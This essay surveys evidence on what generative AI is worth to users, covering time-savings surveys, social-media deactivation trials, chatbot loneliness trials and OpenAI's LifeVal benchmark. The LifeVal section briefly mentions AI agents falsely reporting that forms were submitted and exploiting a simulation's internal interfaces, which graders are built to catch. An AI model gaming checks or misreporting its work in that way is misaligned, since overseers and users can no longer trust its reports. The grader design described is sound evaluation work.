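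Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* tracks self-reported time savings in the United States every quarter. People who used AI for their job in the past week estimate how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Averaged over all workers, with non-users counted as zero, the reported savings were 1.4% of work hours in the last quarter of 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

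The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports from the same survey that, in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used AI for work in the past week and AI assisted 6.3% of all work hours. Savings of 2.2% across all workers therefore come to about 5.5% per user, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. That is almost the same as the 5.4% that *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reported for an earlier round. So most of the growth in time saved seems to have come from more people using AI at work, not from bigger savings per user, although the models improved a great deal in between.

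The figures also imply that each hour of work with AI replaced about an hour and 20 minutes of work without it, an efficiency gain of about a third. That is far below anything the browsing model implies. But people have to guess how long their week's work would have taken without AI. They may forget the time they spent checking answers, and the survey offers only broad ranges, from less than one hour to more than four.

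### Longer hours in exposed occupations

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, found what looks like the opposite. They ranked occupations by how much generative AI could help with their tasks, and compared 2022 with 2023 using the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for a full day in 15-minute intervals. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of this ranking was associated with 3.75 more hours of work and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure a week in 2023.

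Jiang and colleagues suggest three reasons. AI may make an extra hour of work more productive and so more worthwhile. It may help employers monitor their staff. And where workers have little bargaining power, or firms compete hard on price, the gains may go to employers or customers, leaving workers no more able to afford time off. They found that wages were higher in occupations where AI complements human work, which supports the first reason.

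Diaries are more reliable than guesses about time saved, but this study measures exposure to AI rather than use of it, and the two can differ a lot. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that exposure scores explain only part of the variation in adoption, and that in most occupations where anyone uses AI, fewer than half of workers do.

An increase of 3.75 hours a week also seems too large for ChatGPT alone to have caused in its first year, so other changes probably contributed. Even if half of the workers in the more exposed occupations had used AI in 2023, and nobody in the less exposed ones, users would have had to work an average of 7.5 more hours a week to produce that increase. Jiang and colleagues also found that exposure to AI in general, measured from patents, was associated with longer hours from 2004 to 2023. Part of the 2023 increase may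 therefore continue a trend that began long before ChatGPT.

Still, some workers do more when AI speeds them up. Counts, writing for the University of California, describes an eight-month study of a technology company with 200 employees. With AI, the staff worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked.

### How the findings can all be true

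Suppose two analysts each work 40 hours a week and spend 10 of them on reports. AI cuts the time each spends on those reports to 8 hours. The first analyst spends the 2 saved hours on breaks. The second is given another report, which takes 4 hours with AI instead of 5, and now works 42 hours a week.

If asked how much longer the same work would take without AI, the first analyst would say two hours and the second would say three. Bick and colleagues would count both answers as time savings in their survey. A time diary would show a shorter working week for the first analyst and a longer one for the second. Suh and Oh would record unchanged output for the first and higher output for the second. People can therefore report large savings and still work longer hours, because the savings question is about a fixed amount of work, but employers don't keep that amount fixed.

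The results for leisure are harder to reconcile. Blank and colleagues found more leisure browsing, while Jiang and colleagues found less leisure overall. The loss was mostly in activities away from screens, such as socialising and relaxing, which browsing records don't cover. If a household played online games instead of spending an evening with friends, its leisure browsing would rise but its total leisure would not. But screen time in Jiang and colleagues' diaries stayed about the same, so such switches explain only part of the difference. The rest may come from the people and years covered, since the diary study covers workers in 2023, while the browsing study includes students and pensioners and runs to the end of 2024.

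### What an hour is worth

Suppose AI gives someone two extra hours of free time a month, about the same as the extra half-hour of breaks per week in Korea. At an after-tax wage of $20 an hour, those hours are worth $40, more than three times the median stated valuation of $11.48 a month. The wage is realistic for the United States, where average earnings in Jiang and colleagues' sample were $28.10 an hour before tax.

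Part of the gap arises because the two hours are an average and the $11.48 is a median. The survey's mean valuation of $124.50 equals more than six hours at $20 an hour, so by that measure two hours a month looks too low rather than too high.

Multiplying the hours saved by a wage also overvalues tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick. Suppose a task takes 30 minutes without AI and 6 minutes with it, and someone does five such tasks a month. The saving appears to be two hours, or $40 at a wage of $20 an hour. But perhaps the person would have done only one of them without AI, such as a complaint to the bank, and skipped the other four, such as a themed menu for a dinner party. The complaint saves the full 24 minutes, worth $8. Each of the others brings a gain of between nothing and $8, after counting the 6 minutes spent, because the person does it at 6 minutes but wouldn't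 at 30. If those gains average $4, the total gain is $24 instead of $40.

The wage may also be the wrong value for an hour saved. It is right for people who can choose to work a little more or less, but many employees have fixed hours, and students and pensioners may have no wage. American transport officials value an hour saved on a local personal trip at only about half of hourly income. Two hours a month is also only four minutes a day, which is hard to do much with. At $10 an hour, the $24 falls to $12, almost exactly the median valuation. The numbers are invented, so the close match is a coincidence, but the example shows that ordinary corrections can close the gap without assuming that survey respondents were careless.

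Other corrections would reopen the gap. A chatbot may write a better letter than the tenant would have, and some people enjoy using AI. Neither gain shows up as saved time, so a full valuation should be higher than the value of the hours saved. People may also overlook savings of a few minutes when a survey asks how much they would accept to give up AI.

Measuring the time AI saves at work also requires working out who benefits from it. American users report saving 2.2 hours a week, or about 9.5 hours a month, which is worth about $190 at $20 an hour. Self-employed people can keep all of that as free time or income. An employee who uses the time to write another report gains only if the extra work leads to higher pay or a more interesting job. If American employees kept a third of the time as breaks, as the Korean figures suggest, their share would be worth about $63 a month, or less if they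 value a break at their desk less than the same amount of time at home.

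## Testing whether access to AI leaves people better off

Someone might want $100 to give up AI for a month out of habit, because they guess wrongly about what life without it would be like, or because they fear being the only person who doesn't have it. In the surveys, that $100 counts as a gain whatever the reason. Smokers would also want money to go a month without cigarettes, and many of them wish they had never started.

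Researchers have studied habit most closely in social media use. In a field experiment published by Brookings (2026), people paid to cut down on social media still used it less after the payments ended. Participants were also willing to pay for an app that limited their screen time, which suggests they thought they used social media too much. The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* attributes 31% of participants' use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems made worse by habit.

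People may also misjudge how much they would miss something. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid Facebook users to leave for four weeks. Afterwards, those users valued Facebook less than users who had stayed did. They may have found that they needed it less than they thought, or they may have lost the habit.

Fear of being left out is different because the person may be judging their situation correctly. Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs and all of them use AI to polish their applications. If only one person gave up AI, they would look worse than the rest, so each applicant might want a lot of money to give it up. But if all 100 lost access, mostly the same ten people might get the jobs.

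### How a deactivation experiment works

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, ran the largest deactivation experiment on social media, together with Meta, before the 2020 US presidential election. It had six steps:

1. Recruit users. Meta put invitations at the top of people's feeds, and the researchers kept those who would leave the platform for $25 a week.
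2. Survey everyone before anything changes. Participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.
3. Assign people to groups at random. The researchers offered 27% of participants $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay away for only the first week. Because everyone took a break, both groups felt part of the same kind of study, which made them less likely to drop out at different rates or to guess what answers were wanted.
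4. Check who stays away. In the last five weeks, 15% to 20% of the first group used the platform on a typical day, compared with about 90% of the control group.
5. Repeat the survey and compare the groups as originally assigned. Comparing only the people who managed to stay away would be misleading, because they may have been happier to begin with.
6. Adjust for people who came back. The offer reduced use of Facebook by about 87%, so the researchers in effect divided the difference between the groups by 0.87.

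Effects are usually given in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary.

### What happened when people left social media

The 2020 study randomised 2,897 people and covered the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. People who left Facebook spent more time offline, watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. They also reported higher well-being and still used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

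The later study was much larger and found small improvements:

| | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Change in daily use of that app | −37 minutes | −20 minutes |
| Change in daily use of all apps | −9 minutes | About zero |
| Improvement in emotional state | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| New position of a user at the 50th percentile | 52.4th percentile | 51.6th percentile |

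On average, this is equivalent to 3.8% of people saying that they feel happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook result is statistically solid, but the Instagram result is weaker because it misses the researchers' significance threshold after they adjust for the many other outcomes they tested.

People who left Instagram spent all the freed time on other apps, so the experiment compared Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube rather than with life offline. The result of an AI trial would also depend on what people used instead.

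Feeling slightly happier is also different from being better off. Someone may be right to accept a little more anxiety in order to follow the news or keep in touch with a cousin abroad.

The choice of participants would be a bigger problem in a study of AI. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the experiment, and the researchers excluded everyone who wanted more than $25 a week, or roughly $100 a month. The curve fitted to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' AI survey implies that about 29% of users would refuse $100 a month to give up AI, and that these users account for over 90% of the estimated surplus. If an AI trial used the same limit, we would learn almost nothing from it about the people who supposedly gain the most.

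### When everyone leaves at once

Paying individuals to leave a social media platform doesn't show how they would feel if their friends left too. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students about both situations. Their main samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. The students repeatedly chose between keeping their account and leaving for four weeks for various sums, and the researchers told them some choices would be carried out.

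| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok, average user | Instagram, average user |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student, after the other participants at their university have been asked to leave for money | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants at the university, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit. By these figures, being without TikTok while others have it is $79 worse than nobody having it. Using TikTok reduces that loss to $24, which is why people keep using it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a "product market trap". When they asked users why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

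About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave the platform. Including students who don't use TikTok raises the average payment from $24 to $43, according to The Hamilton Project.

The exact amounts may be unreliable. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably like the platforms more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part. The mass deactivation also depended on recruiting two-thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram study thought it had about a 45% chance of happening.

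The researchers also promised to pay the other students whatever they required, so a generous student might have voted for everyone to leave so that classmates would get the money. Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with map apps, where generosity should matter just as much but fear of missing out should matter little. The value of map apps also fell when everyone would lose them, so something besides fear of missing out probably affected the answers. But their value stayed well above zero, so the method alone probably didn't turn TikTok's value negative.

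### How similar chatbots are

Like social media, chatbots are mostly free, always available and easy to turn to without thinking. One person's use can also put others at a disadvantage in graded coursework and job applications.

For many everyday uses, though, chatbots are more like maps. A recipe or a letter to a landlord written by a chatbot is just as useful to someone whose friends don't use chatbots. Trap-like effects are therefore most likely where people compete, and a single valuation of AI combines competitive uses with the rest. Researchers could separate them by asking students how much money they would accept to give up AI while their classmates kept it, and then how much they would accept if the whole class gave it up.

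Alternatives to a product may also improve when everyone stops using it. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that people valued other social apps substantially more under a proposed ban on TikTok than when they alone gave it up. If chatbots disappeared, online forums might become more useful because more people would ask and answer questions there. A survey that asks people to imagine that only they lose access to AI would miss this improvement and overstate what society would lose if everyone did.

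### Trials of general chatbots

As of early December 2026, no published trial seems to have paid people to give up general chatbots. Existing trials instead assign people to use a chatbot, mostly for conversation, and measure loneliness or mood.

In the best-known trial, by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use.

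None of the assigned modes or conversation types had a clear overall effect, according to the online bibliography Human-AI Coevolution. But with about 327 people per mode, a simple comparison of two modes would reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more, which is over three times the effect of leaving Facebook.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the heaviest users showed more signs of emotional dependence and felt less socially connected. But people chose how much to use ChatGPT, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. When Allcott and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in their social media data, without using the random assignment, the results were biased in unpredictable directions.

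Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can show whether voice is better than text, but not whether either is better than having no chatbot.

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) describes a French trial in which half of the participants were asked to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. They became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than a control group who carried on as usual, and they ate more dinners alone. Yet they rated their conversations with AI as pleasant, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), which puts the number of participants at 12,365.

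The researchers had anticipated such a split in their plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026). They noted that people who ruminate with a chatbot might want more money to give it up even if their well-being doesn't improve. A valuation survey would then record a harm as a benefit.

The trial is good evidence against telling people to have personal conversations with a chatbot every day. It is weaker evidence about access to AI in general, since most people use chatbots for other things and confide in them only when they feel like it. The control group also had no comparable task, so part of the harm could come from dwelling on personal problems every day, with or without AI.

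A smaller trial had a better comparison for this purpose. In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) had 296 new university students text a supportive chatbot, text another student or write a brief journal entry every day for two weeks. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that students who texted a person became less lonely, while those who texted the chatbot ended up as lonely as the journal writers. The chatbot did improve students' mood right after each chat.

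That may help explain why *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about apps designed for companionship. A chat can relieve loneliness for an evening without changing how lonely someone is a month later. The student trial also had only about 100 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### A mental-health app that people soon stopped using

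The most encouraging trial tested Mindsurf, a specialised app that combines an AI chatbot trained in techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy with a mood diary and guided exercises. For *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) recruited 1,964 Mexican women with mild to severe distress and gave a random half free access for up to six months.

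Mental health improved by 0.29 SD on average over the six months, nearly five times the effect of leaving Facebook and within the range that earlier studies found for psychotherapy. Severe symptoms became up to 27% less common. The women slept better, and an index of work outcomes, including missed days and hours worked, improved by 0.10 SD. They were also 35% more likely to have seen a therapist in the previous month, so the app didn't replace human care.

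They achieved this with little use of the app. In the first week, 82% of the women with access used it, but fewer than 10% were still active at six months. Total use averaged 242 minutes. Angelucci and colleagues randomly extended access from three months to six for some women, who used the app 39% more but gained nothing further. This is probably because the women learned useful habits early on and kept them up without the app.

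Valuation methods could therefore miss almost all of a benefit like this. By month six, most of the women might have given up the app for a few pesos, because they had already got what they needed from it. The same methods may overstate the benefits of social media, since people want substantial sums to give up something that may be making them slightly less happy.

The women in the trial knew whether they had the app and reported their own symptoms, so some of the improvement may reflect hope or politeness. All of them were distressed and interested in digital help, so they had more to gain than most people. The trial also tested the chatbot, diary and exercises together, so it doesn't show how much the chatbot contributed.

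### Which outcome to measure

Mood is a sensible outcome to measure for a mental-health app but a poor one for a tool that writes letters. In Allcott and colleagues' samples, people earning $50,000 to $100,000 a year scored 0.16 SD higher on emotional state than people earning less than $50,000, after accounting for other characteristics. If the groups' average incomes differ by $40,000 and income causes the whole difference in mood, a gain of $1,500 a year, about the mean valuation in the AI survey, would improve mood by only about 0.006 SD.

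A trial that measures only mood is therefore much more likely to detect the harm from a chatbot that makes people lonely than the benefit from one that saves them money and paperwork. Even if such a trial finds no effect on happiness, the $172 billion estimate could still be right.

Researchers could get around this by also measuring what the tool is supposed to improve. In a trial of household use, they could record which chores people finished, how long these took and what people spent on professional help. Effects on these outcomes should be much larger relative to the normal variation between people. The researchers would need to choose the outcomes in advance, because if they measured enough chores, some would appear to improve by chance.

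### How long to run it, and what to do about lost skills

A week-long trial would mostly measure the initial disruption. A longer one gives people time to adapt, but more of them will drop out or cheat, and the AI models will change in the meantime.

Many people find it hard to give up a service for even a month. In a survey for *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues sent real offers to 381 Facebook users who had agreed to leave the site for a month in return for a stated sum. Only 170 accepted, and 113 completed the month.

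Loss of skill is harder to measure because AI use can hide it. A student who uses a chatbot for every assignment may get better marks all year and then fail an exam taken without it. The newsletter Ninzaverse describes a randomised experiment in which 1,222 people worked on fraction problems, some with access to ChatGPT. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers took ChatGPT away. The people who lost access then solved fewer problems and skipped more than those who had worked without it from the start. The difference could reflect a brief loss of motivation rather than a lasting loss of skill, and only a later test could show which.

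A trial should test everyone both with and without AI, and repeat the tests months later. How much a weaker skill matters depends on the skill. A tenant who gets worse at writing formal letters loses little if a chatbot is always available, but a child who never learns fractions may struggle with later mathematics.

Long-term effects are hard to measure because the groups become alike once the payments stop and everybody uses AI again. Researchers could instead have some schools, chosen at random, introduce an AI tool a year before others. Because whole classes would gain access together, the trial would also help show whether pupils benefit or merely keep up with each other. But pupils in the schools that wait could still use free chatbots at home, so the trial would measure the effect of the school's tool, not of AI as a whole.

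### How many people a small effect requires

For two groups of equal size, the standard formula is:

Participants per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. For an effect of 0.05 SD, slightly smaller than the effect of leaving Facebook, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.0025 = 6,272 people per group, or 12,544 in total, which is about the size of the French trial.

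Because the formula divides by d squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. This makes cheating expensive. If some people in the paid group keep using chatbots and some controls rarely use them, the difference in use between the groups may be only half of what was planned, and the measured effect shrinks with it. Surveying people beforehand helps, because it lets researchers account for differences in mood that existed before the trial:

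| Situation | People needed in total |
|---|---|
| True effect of 0.05 SD, everyone complies | 12,544 |
| Same, with answers before and after correlated at 0.6 | 8,028 |
| Same correlation, but only half the planned difference in use | 32,113 |
| Same again, and 20% of people drop out | 40,141 |
| True effect of 0.006 SD, everyone complies, no earlier survey | About 870,000 |

The last row is the mood effect calculated from income, and it shows why happiness surveys can't settle whether a benefit of that size exists.

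Paying 6,272 people $100 each to go without AI for a month would cost about $630,000. Offering $500 each would bring in many of the users who value AI most, but would raise the cost to about $3.1 million. Even then, some users would probably refuse, since 12% of respondents in the AI survey turned down $500.

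## Building users' benefits into AI evaluations

Few organisations could repeat a trial of 12,544 people for every new model, and OpenAI alone released at least five models between December 2025 and September 2026. A benchmark takes far less time and money, so developers can run one before release, while they can still change the model. To make a benchmark reflect what users value, the evaluator must choose tasks, weight them, define success, grade the answers, and check whether high scores correlate with real gains.

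### Choosing the tasks

Conversation records show what people already use AI for. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated system to classify a representative sample of conversations. OpenAI, whose economists ran the study with David Deming of Harvard, puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations. By mid-2025, about 73% of messages were unrelated to work. Practical guidance and writing each made up about 28% of messages, seeking information 21%, and programming only 4%. These findings support Cowen's case for testing common uses.

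The mix of uses varies by country. A later study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In its Indian sample, 18.5% of conversations were about work, compared with 27% of messages worldwide in the earlier study. Across the four countries, coursework was about as common as work. A benchmark based on American habits may therefore give too little weight to studying.

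Chatbot logs leave out tasks that people haven't yet thought of giving to a chatbot. Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason not to rely on logs in *LifeVal*, an OpenAI paper on a benchmark of everyday tasks. Counting messages also makes some tasks look more popular than they are, because a user who gets a bad answer may send four more messages to fix it.

Logs contain little evidence of value either. UNU, the United Nations University, reports in its summary of the 2025 study that users ask for information or advice in 49% of messages and ask ChatGPT to do something in 40%, and that the requests for information or advice get the highest quality ratings. But those ratings come from an automated classifier, and human raters barely agreed on quality themselves, according to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*. Their agreement was 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance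 and 1 is perfect. Even reliable ratings wouldn't show whether users benefited, because a tenant who is satisfied with the advice may still lose the deposit.

Time-use surveys, in which people record everything they did in a day, avoid the blind spot because they cover activities done with or without AI. But someone who writes to a landlord would probably record it as dealing with housing, so the surveys would miss almost all writing, which is one of the biggest categories in the logs.

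Evaluators can also pick the tasks themselves. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025) tests ten models on shopping, food, gaming and DIY, but not on health or paperwork. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue against covering the whole economy. They expect AI revenue to come first from a few fields such as chip design and finance, so their benchmark covers those and skips government, real estate and insurance. That makes sense for tracking the most advanced models or forecasting sales, but it would be a poor guide to users' benefits, since helping a tenant write a letter can benefit the tenant and still earn an AI company almost nothing.

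### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose one person has three tasks in a year and can use either of two models. Scores run from 0 to 100, and willingness to pay (WTP) is the most the person would pay for perfect help with a given task all year.

| Task | Times a year | Hours a year | WTP a year | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing dinner | 90 | 15 | $10 | 95 | 80 |
| Planning weekend trips | 9 | 27 | $30 | 80 | 70 |
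| Filing a tax return | 1 | 8 | $60 | 40 | 90 |

To get an overall score, the evaluator multiplies each task's score by its share of the total and adds up the results:

| Tasks weighted by | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 93.1 | 79.2 |
| Time spent | 78.1 | 76.2 |
| WTP | 57.5 | 83.0 |
| Nothing (simple average) | 71.7 | 80.0 |

Model A wins on frequency and time, and Model B wins on WTP and in the simple average, although neither model has changed.

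Task frequency is easy to get from logs and doesn't require anyone to estimate the monetary value of a recipe. It works well as a weight when tasks matter about equally, but in this example it gives the tax return a weight of 1%. Time spent better reflects how burdensome a task is. But Yang and colleagues note that some short or rare tasks, such as choosing health insurance, have large consequences, while sleep takes many hours but an assistant can do little about it.

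WTP seems the best of the three in principle because it takes the stakes into account. Apart from survey errors, its main drawback is that it gives more weight to people with more money. A rich person might pay $500 for help with a holiday, while a poor tenant might pay only $50 for help with a deposit that covers next month's food. An evaluator can reduce this bias by converting each person's answers into shares of that person's total before averaging them.

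A simple average also weights the tasks, and the weights depend on how the evaluator divides up the list. If one of three tasks is a tax return, splitting it into a federal and a state return raises the weight of taxes from a third to a half. Since no weighting is right for everyone, evaluators should publish the score for each task so that readers can apply their own weights.

### What a score is worth

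A grader can mark an answer as right or wrong, or use a rubric, a list of requirements that each earn points. Rubrics suit tasks where partial success is useful. If an assistant orders nine of the ten groceries on a list, the user still gets most of what they need. But a tax return with nine correct entries and the wrong bank account number could also score 90%, and the user wouldn't receive the refund. For tasks like this, the rubric needs some items that the model must get right to score anything.

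The score also needs a baseline. People's WTP for perfect help depends on how well they would manage without it, so a model earns only the part of that sum that corresponds to the improvement it brings:

Value of help = WTP × (model's score − person's own score) / (100 − person's own score)

Suppose the person in the example would score 75 on dinners, 65 on trips and 85 on the tax return without AI. Model B scores 5 points higher on each, so it provides $2 of the $10 for dinners, $4.29 of the $30 for trips and $20 of the $60 for taxes, or about $26 in total. Its benchmark score is 83, but it provides only 26% of the value of a perfect assistant. Model A provides about $21, as long as the person knows not to trust it with taxes. Someone who did trust it would end up with a worse return than they could have prepared alone.

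The formula weights every point equally, but points are rarely worth the same. A score of 80% on everyday tasks can mean a large benefit or almost none, depending on how well people already do them.

### How OpenAI built LifeVal

Yang and colleagues took their list of activities from the American Time Use Survey and from a database of similar surveys in 25 countries. They removed paid work, which another OpenAI benchmark covers, and merged activities that were nearly the same. They acknowledge that the surveys may miss newer tasks.

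To weight the activities, the researchers surveyed Americans about a "perfect digital superassistant". It would know the user's preferences, make no mistakes, give perfect advice and carry out digital chores, but do no physical work. For each activity, respondents stated the most they would have paid for the assistant's help throughout 2025. Of the 3,837 people who completed the survey, the researchers used only the answers of the 1,826 who passed all five checks of attention and understanding. This probably made the answers more careful but the sample less representative.

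Each person valued up to 30 activities, so the average activity has at most about 370 answers. Before averaging, the researchers lowered the top 5% of answers for each activity to the 95th percentile. This limits the influence of people who enter very large amounts, much like the $500 cap in the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

They then planned a set of 800 tasks and divided it among the activities in proportion to stated value. Rounding down left 148 activities with at least one task each, and 702 tasks in all. The published scores are simple averages over 169 tasks, so they reflect WTP only to the extent that the 169 kept the proportions of the 702, which is hard with so many activities and so few tasks.

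Yang and colleagues also compared the valuations with household spending, wages in related occupations and people's feelings during each activity. The match was moderate, with an R² of about 0.4. They think it was no closer because willingness to pay captures something the other measures miss, such as the long-run importance of managing one's finances. That may be right, but noisy survey answers would also lower the R².

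Each test case's writer had done the task several times and had lived with the results for over a year. The writers shared their ChatGPT histories, with personal details removed or replaced, and wrote a rubric for what would have been right for them. Given a person's history, even a vague question such as what to have for dinner has better and worse answers. Reviewers also checked that each task was difficult enough, so the set probably leaves out many of the easy requests that are common in the logs.

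The model works in simulated websites and apps, and a grader based on GPT-5.6 marks the result against the rubric. The grader has access to the changes in the simulation, so reporting that a form was submitted earns no credit unless it was. A second grader gives zero to any attempt that exploits the simulation's internal interfaces.

To check the automated grader, seventeen people graded 30 of GPT-5.5's attempts. Their average grade was 83.6%, compared with 84.2% from the automated grader, and the two sets of grades had a correlation of 0.86. This is good evidence that the automated averages are about right for GPT-5.5. The automated grader also marked GPT-5.6's work, which the check did not cover, so the grader could still give higher grades to answers that resemble its own.

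### The scores, and who produced them

박정환 (2026), in *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, a post on a Korean developer forum, extracted the exact scores from OpenAI's interactive chart:

| Model | Released | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 80.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 80.6% |

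The scores are averages of rubric points over several attempts, so 80.6% doesn't mean GPT-6 Astra completed 80.6% of the tasks. The paper gives no score for people doing the tasks without AI, so users could gain much less than the score suggests.

Progress has slowed sharply since March, even though models still often give wrong information or recommendations. Cowen expected everyday usefulness to level off for a different reason, that the answers would already be correct. In one analysis, models met only a third of the requirements that depended on a user's past conversations, compared with 56% of those that depended on details supplied with the task. Better use of personal history could therefore raise scores a good deal.

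A model may lose points for behavior that doesn't make it worse for users. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra more often left a required action undone or reported that it couldn't verify something, and they link this to the model being better aligned. Many people would rather have an assistant that stops before paying an unfamiliar website.

An evaluation of benefits should also report the cost next to the score. At their highest effort settings, GPT-5.6 scored 82.6% at an estimated $9.65 per attempt and GPT-6 Astra scored 82.5% at $20.04. At $9.65 per order, having a model place a weekly grocery order would cost about $500 a year, but respondents valued perfect help with all their shopping at only about $267 a year. A grocery order would probably cost less than the average task, and prices are falling.

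OpenAI built the test, ran it on its own models and used it over the past year to decide what to improve. If the tasks are realistic, a company that works to raise its score is working on things people want. But the rise in the score from 49.3% to 80.6% probably overstates how much the models improved at everyday tasks that OpenAI wasn't tracking. 박정환 found no public version of the full task set, so outsiders could not reproduce the scores or compare other companies' models.

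OpenAI's public examples also score well above the 80.6% average. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*, lists 93.1% for finding a kindergarten, 98.0% for organising flood volunteers and 90.4% for planning meals for a parent with diabetes.

### Why $1.7 trillion is too high

Yang and colleagues added up the average valuations of the 148 activities, scaled the total to the American population and got about $1.7 trillion a year. That is about ten times the $172 billion estimate for the AI tools people have now.

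The valuations in the paper's table add up to about $6,360 a year per respondent, or $530 a month. The average is only about $43 a year per activity, which seems reasonable for perfect help with one's finances or a child's schooling. But no respondent agreed to pay the total, since each saw at most 30 activities and was asked about them one at a time.

When people are asked separately what they would pay for each kind of help, their answers can add up to more than they can afford, because each answer leaves out what they would spend on the others. Someone with $1,500 a year to spare could truthfully offer $1,000 for help with finances and $1,000 for help with childcare, but could not pay both.

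The same problem arises with time. Suppose an assistant saves someone 10 hours a year on each of ten tasks. The first 10 hours are worth $20 an hour to that person, the next 10 are worth $18 an hour, and so on down to $2 an hour for the last 10, because they spend free time on the most pressing things first.

| Question | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| What is help with this one task worth, if you have no other help? | 10 × $200 | $2,000 |
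| What is help with all ten tasks worth? | $200 + $180 + … + $20 | $1,100 |
| What would you lose if help with this one task stopped? | 10 × $20 | $200 |

If help with one task makes help with the others less valuable, adding up the first kind of answer overstates the total benefit, and adding up the last kind understates it. The errors would be reversed if the tasks reinforced each other, for instance if an assistant that managed someone's finances could also do their taxes better. But respondents were already imagining perfect help with each task, which leaves little room for help with one to improve help with another.

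Overlapping activities probably inflate the total further. Phone calls to service providers add $234 a year per respondent, but the total also includes separate valuations for using many of those services. Volunteering adds $386, more than twice the $160 for job searches and interviews, perhaps because the list splits volunteering into many small activities and people offer a few dollars for each.

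Yang and colleagues could have reduced these errors by also asking what the whole assistant was worth and scaling the separate valuations to add up to that amount. The errors affect the headline total more than they affect the benchmark. If every valuation is three times too high, the total is wrong but the benchmark's weights are unchanged. However, splitting activities finely does distort the weights.

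Even a correct total would be only a potential benefit, because the perfect assistant doesn't exist. Multiplying $1.7 trillion by GPT-6 Astra's 80.6% wouldn't give the realised benefit, since the score doesn't measure how many people use the model or what they would do without it. The total also isn't consumer surplus, because it is what people would pay, with no price subtracted. In the card records that Egan and colleagues studied, people paid far less, though for much less than a perfect assistant.

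### Testing how a model treats people

LifeVal rewards a model for finishing a task, even when users would be better off doing part of it themselves. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a 2026 benchmark of how models treat users throughout a conversation. It has 460 measures of good behaviour, such as recommending professional mental health support, and 349 of bad behaviour, such as making value judgments on the user's behalf.

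For each measure, an AI model writes three situations and adapts each to a teenager and an adult. Another model plays the user, who has a hidden goal and puts pressure on the chatbot at set points. A third model reads the conversation and decides whether the measured behaviour occurred. With 809 measures, six versions of each and ten chatbots, this produced 48,540 conversations.

The chatbots showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of tests and avoided the undesired behaviour in 53.1%. The researchers conclude that models promote good outcomes more reliably than they avoid bad ones. The two percentages come from different measures, though, so the gap may exist partly because the tests of bad behaviour were harder.

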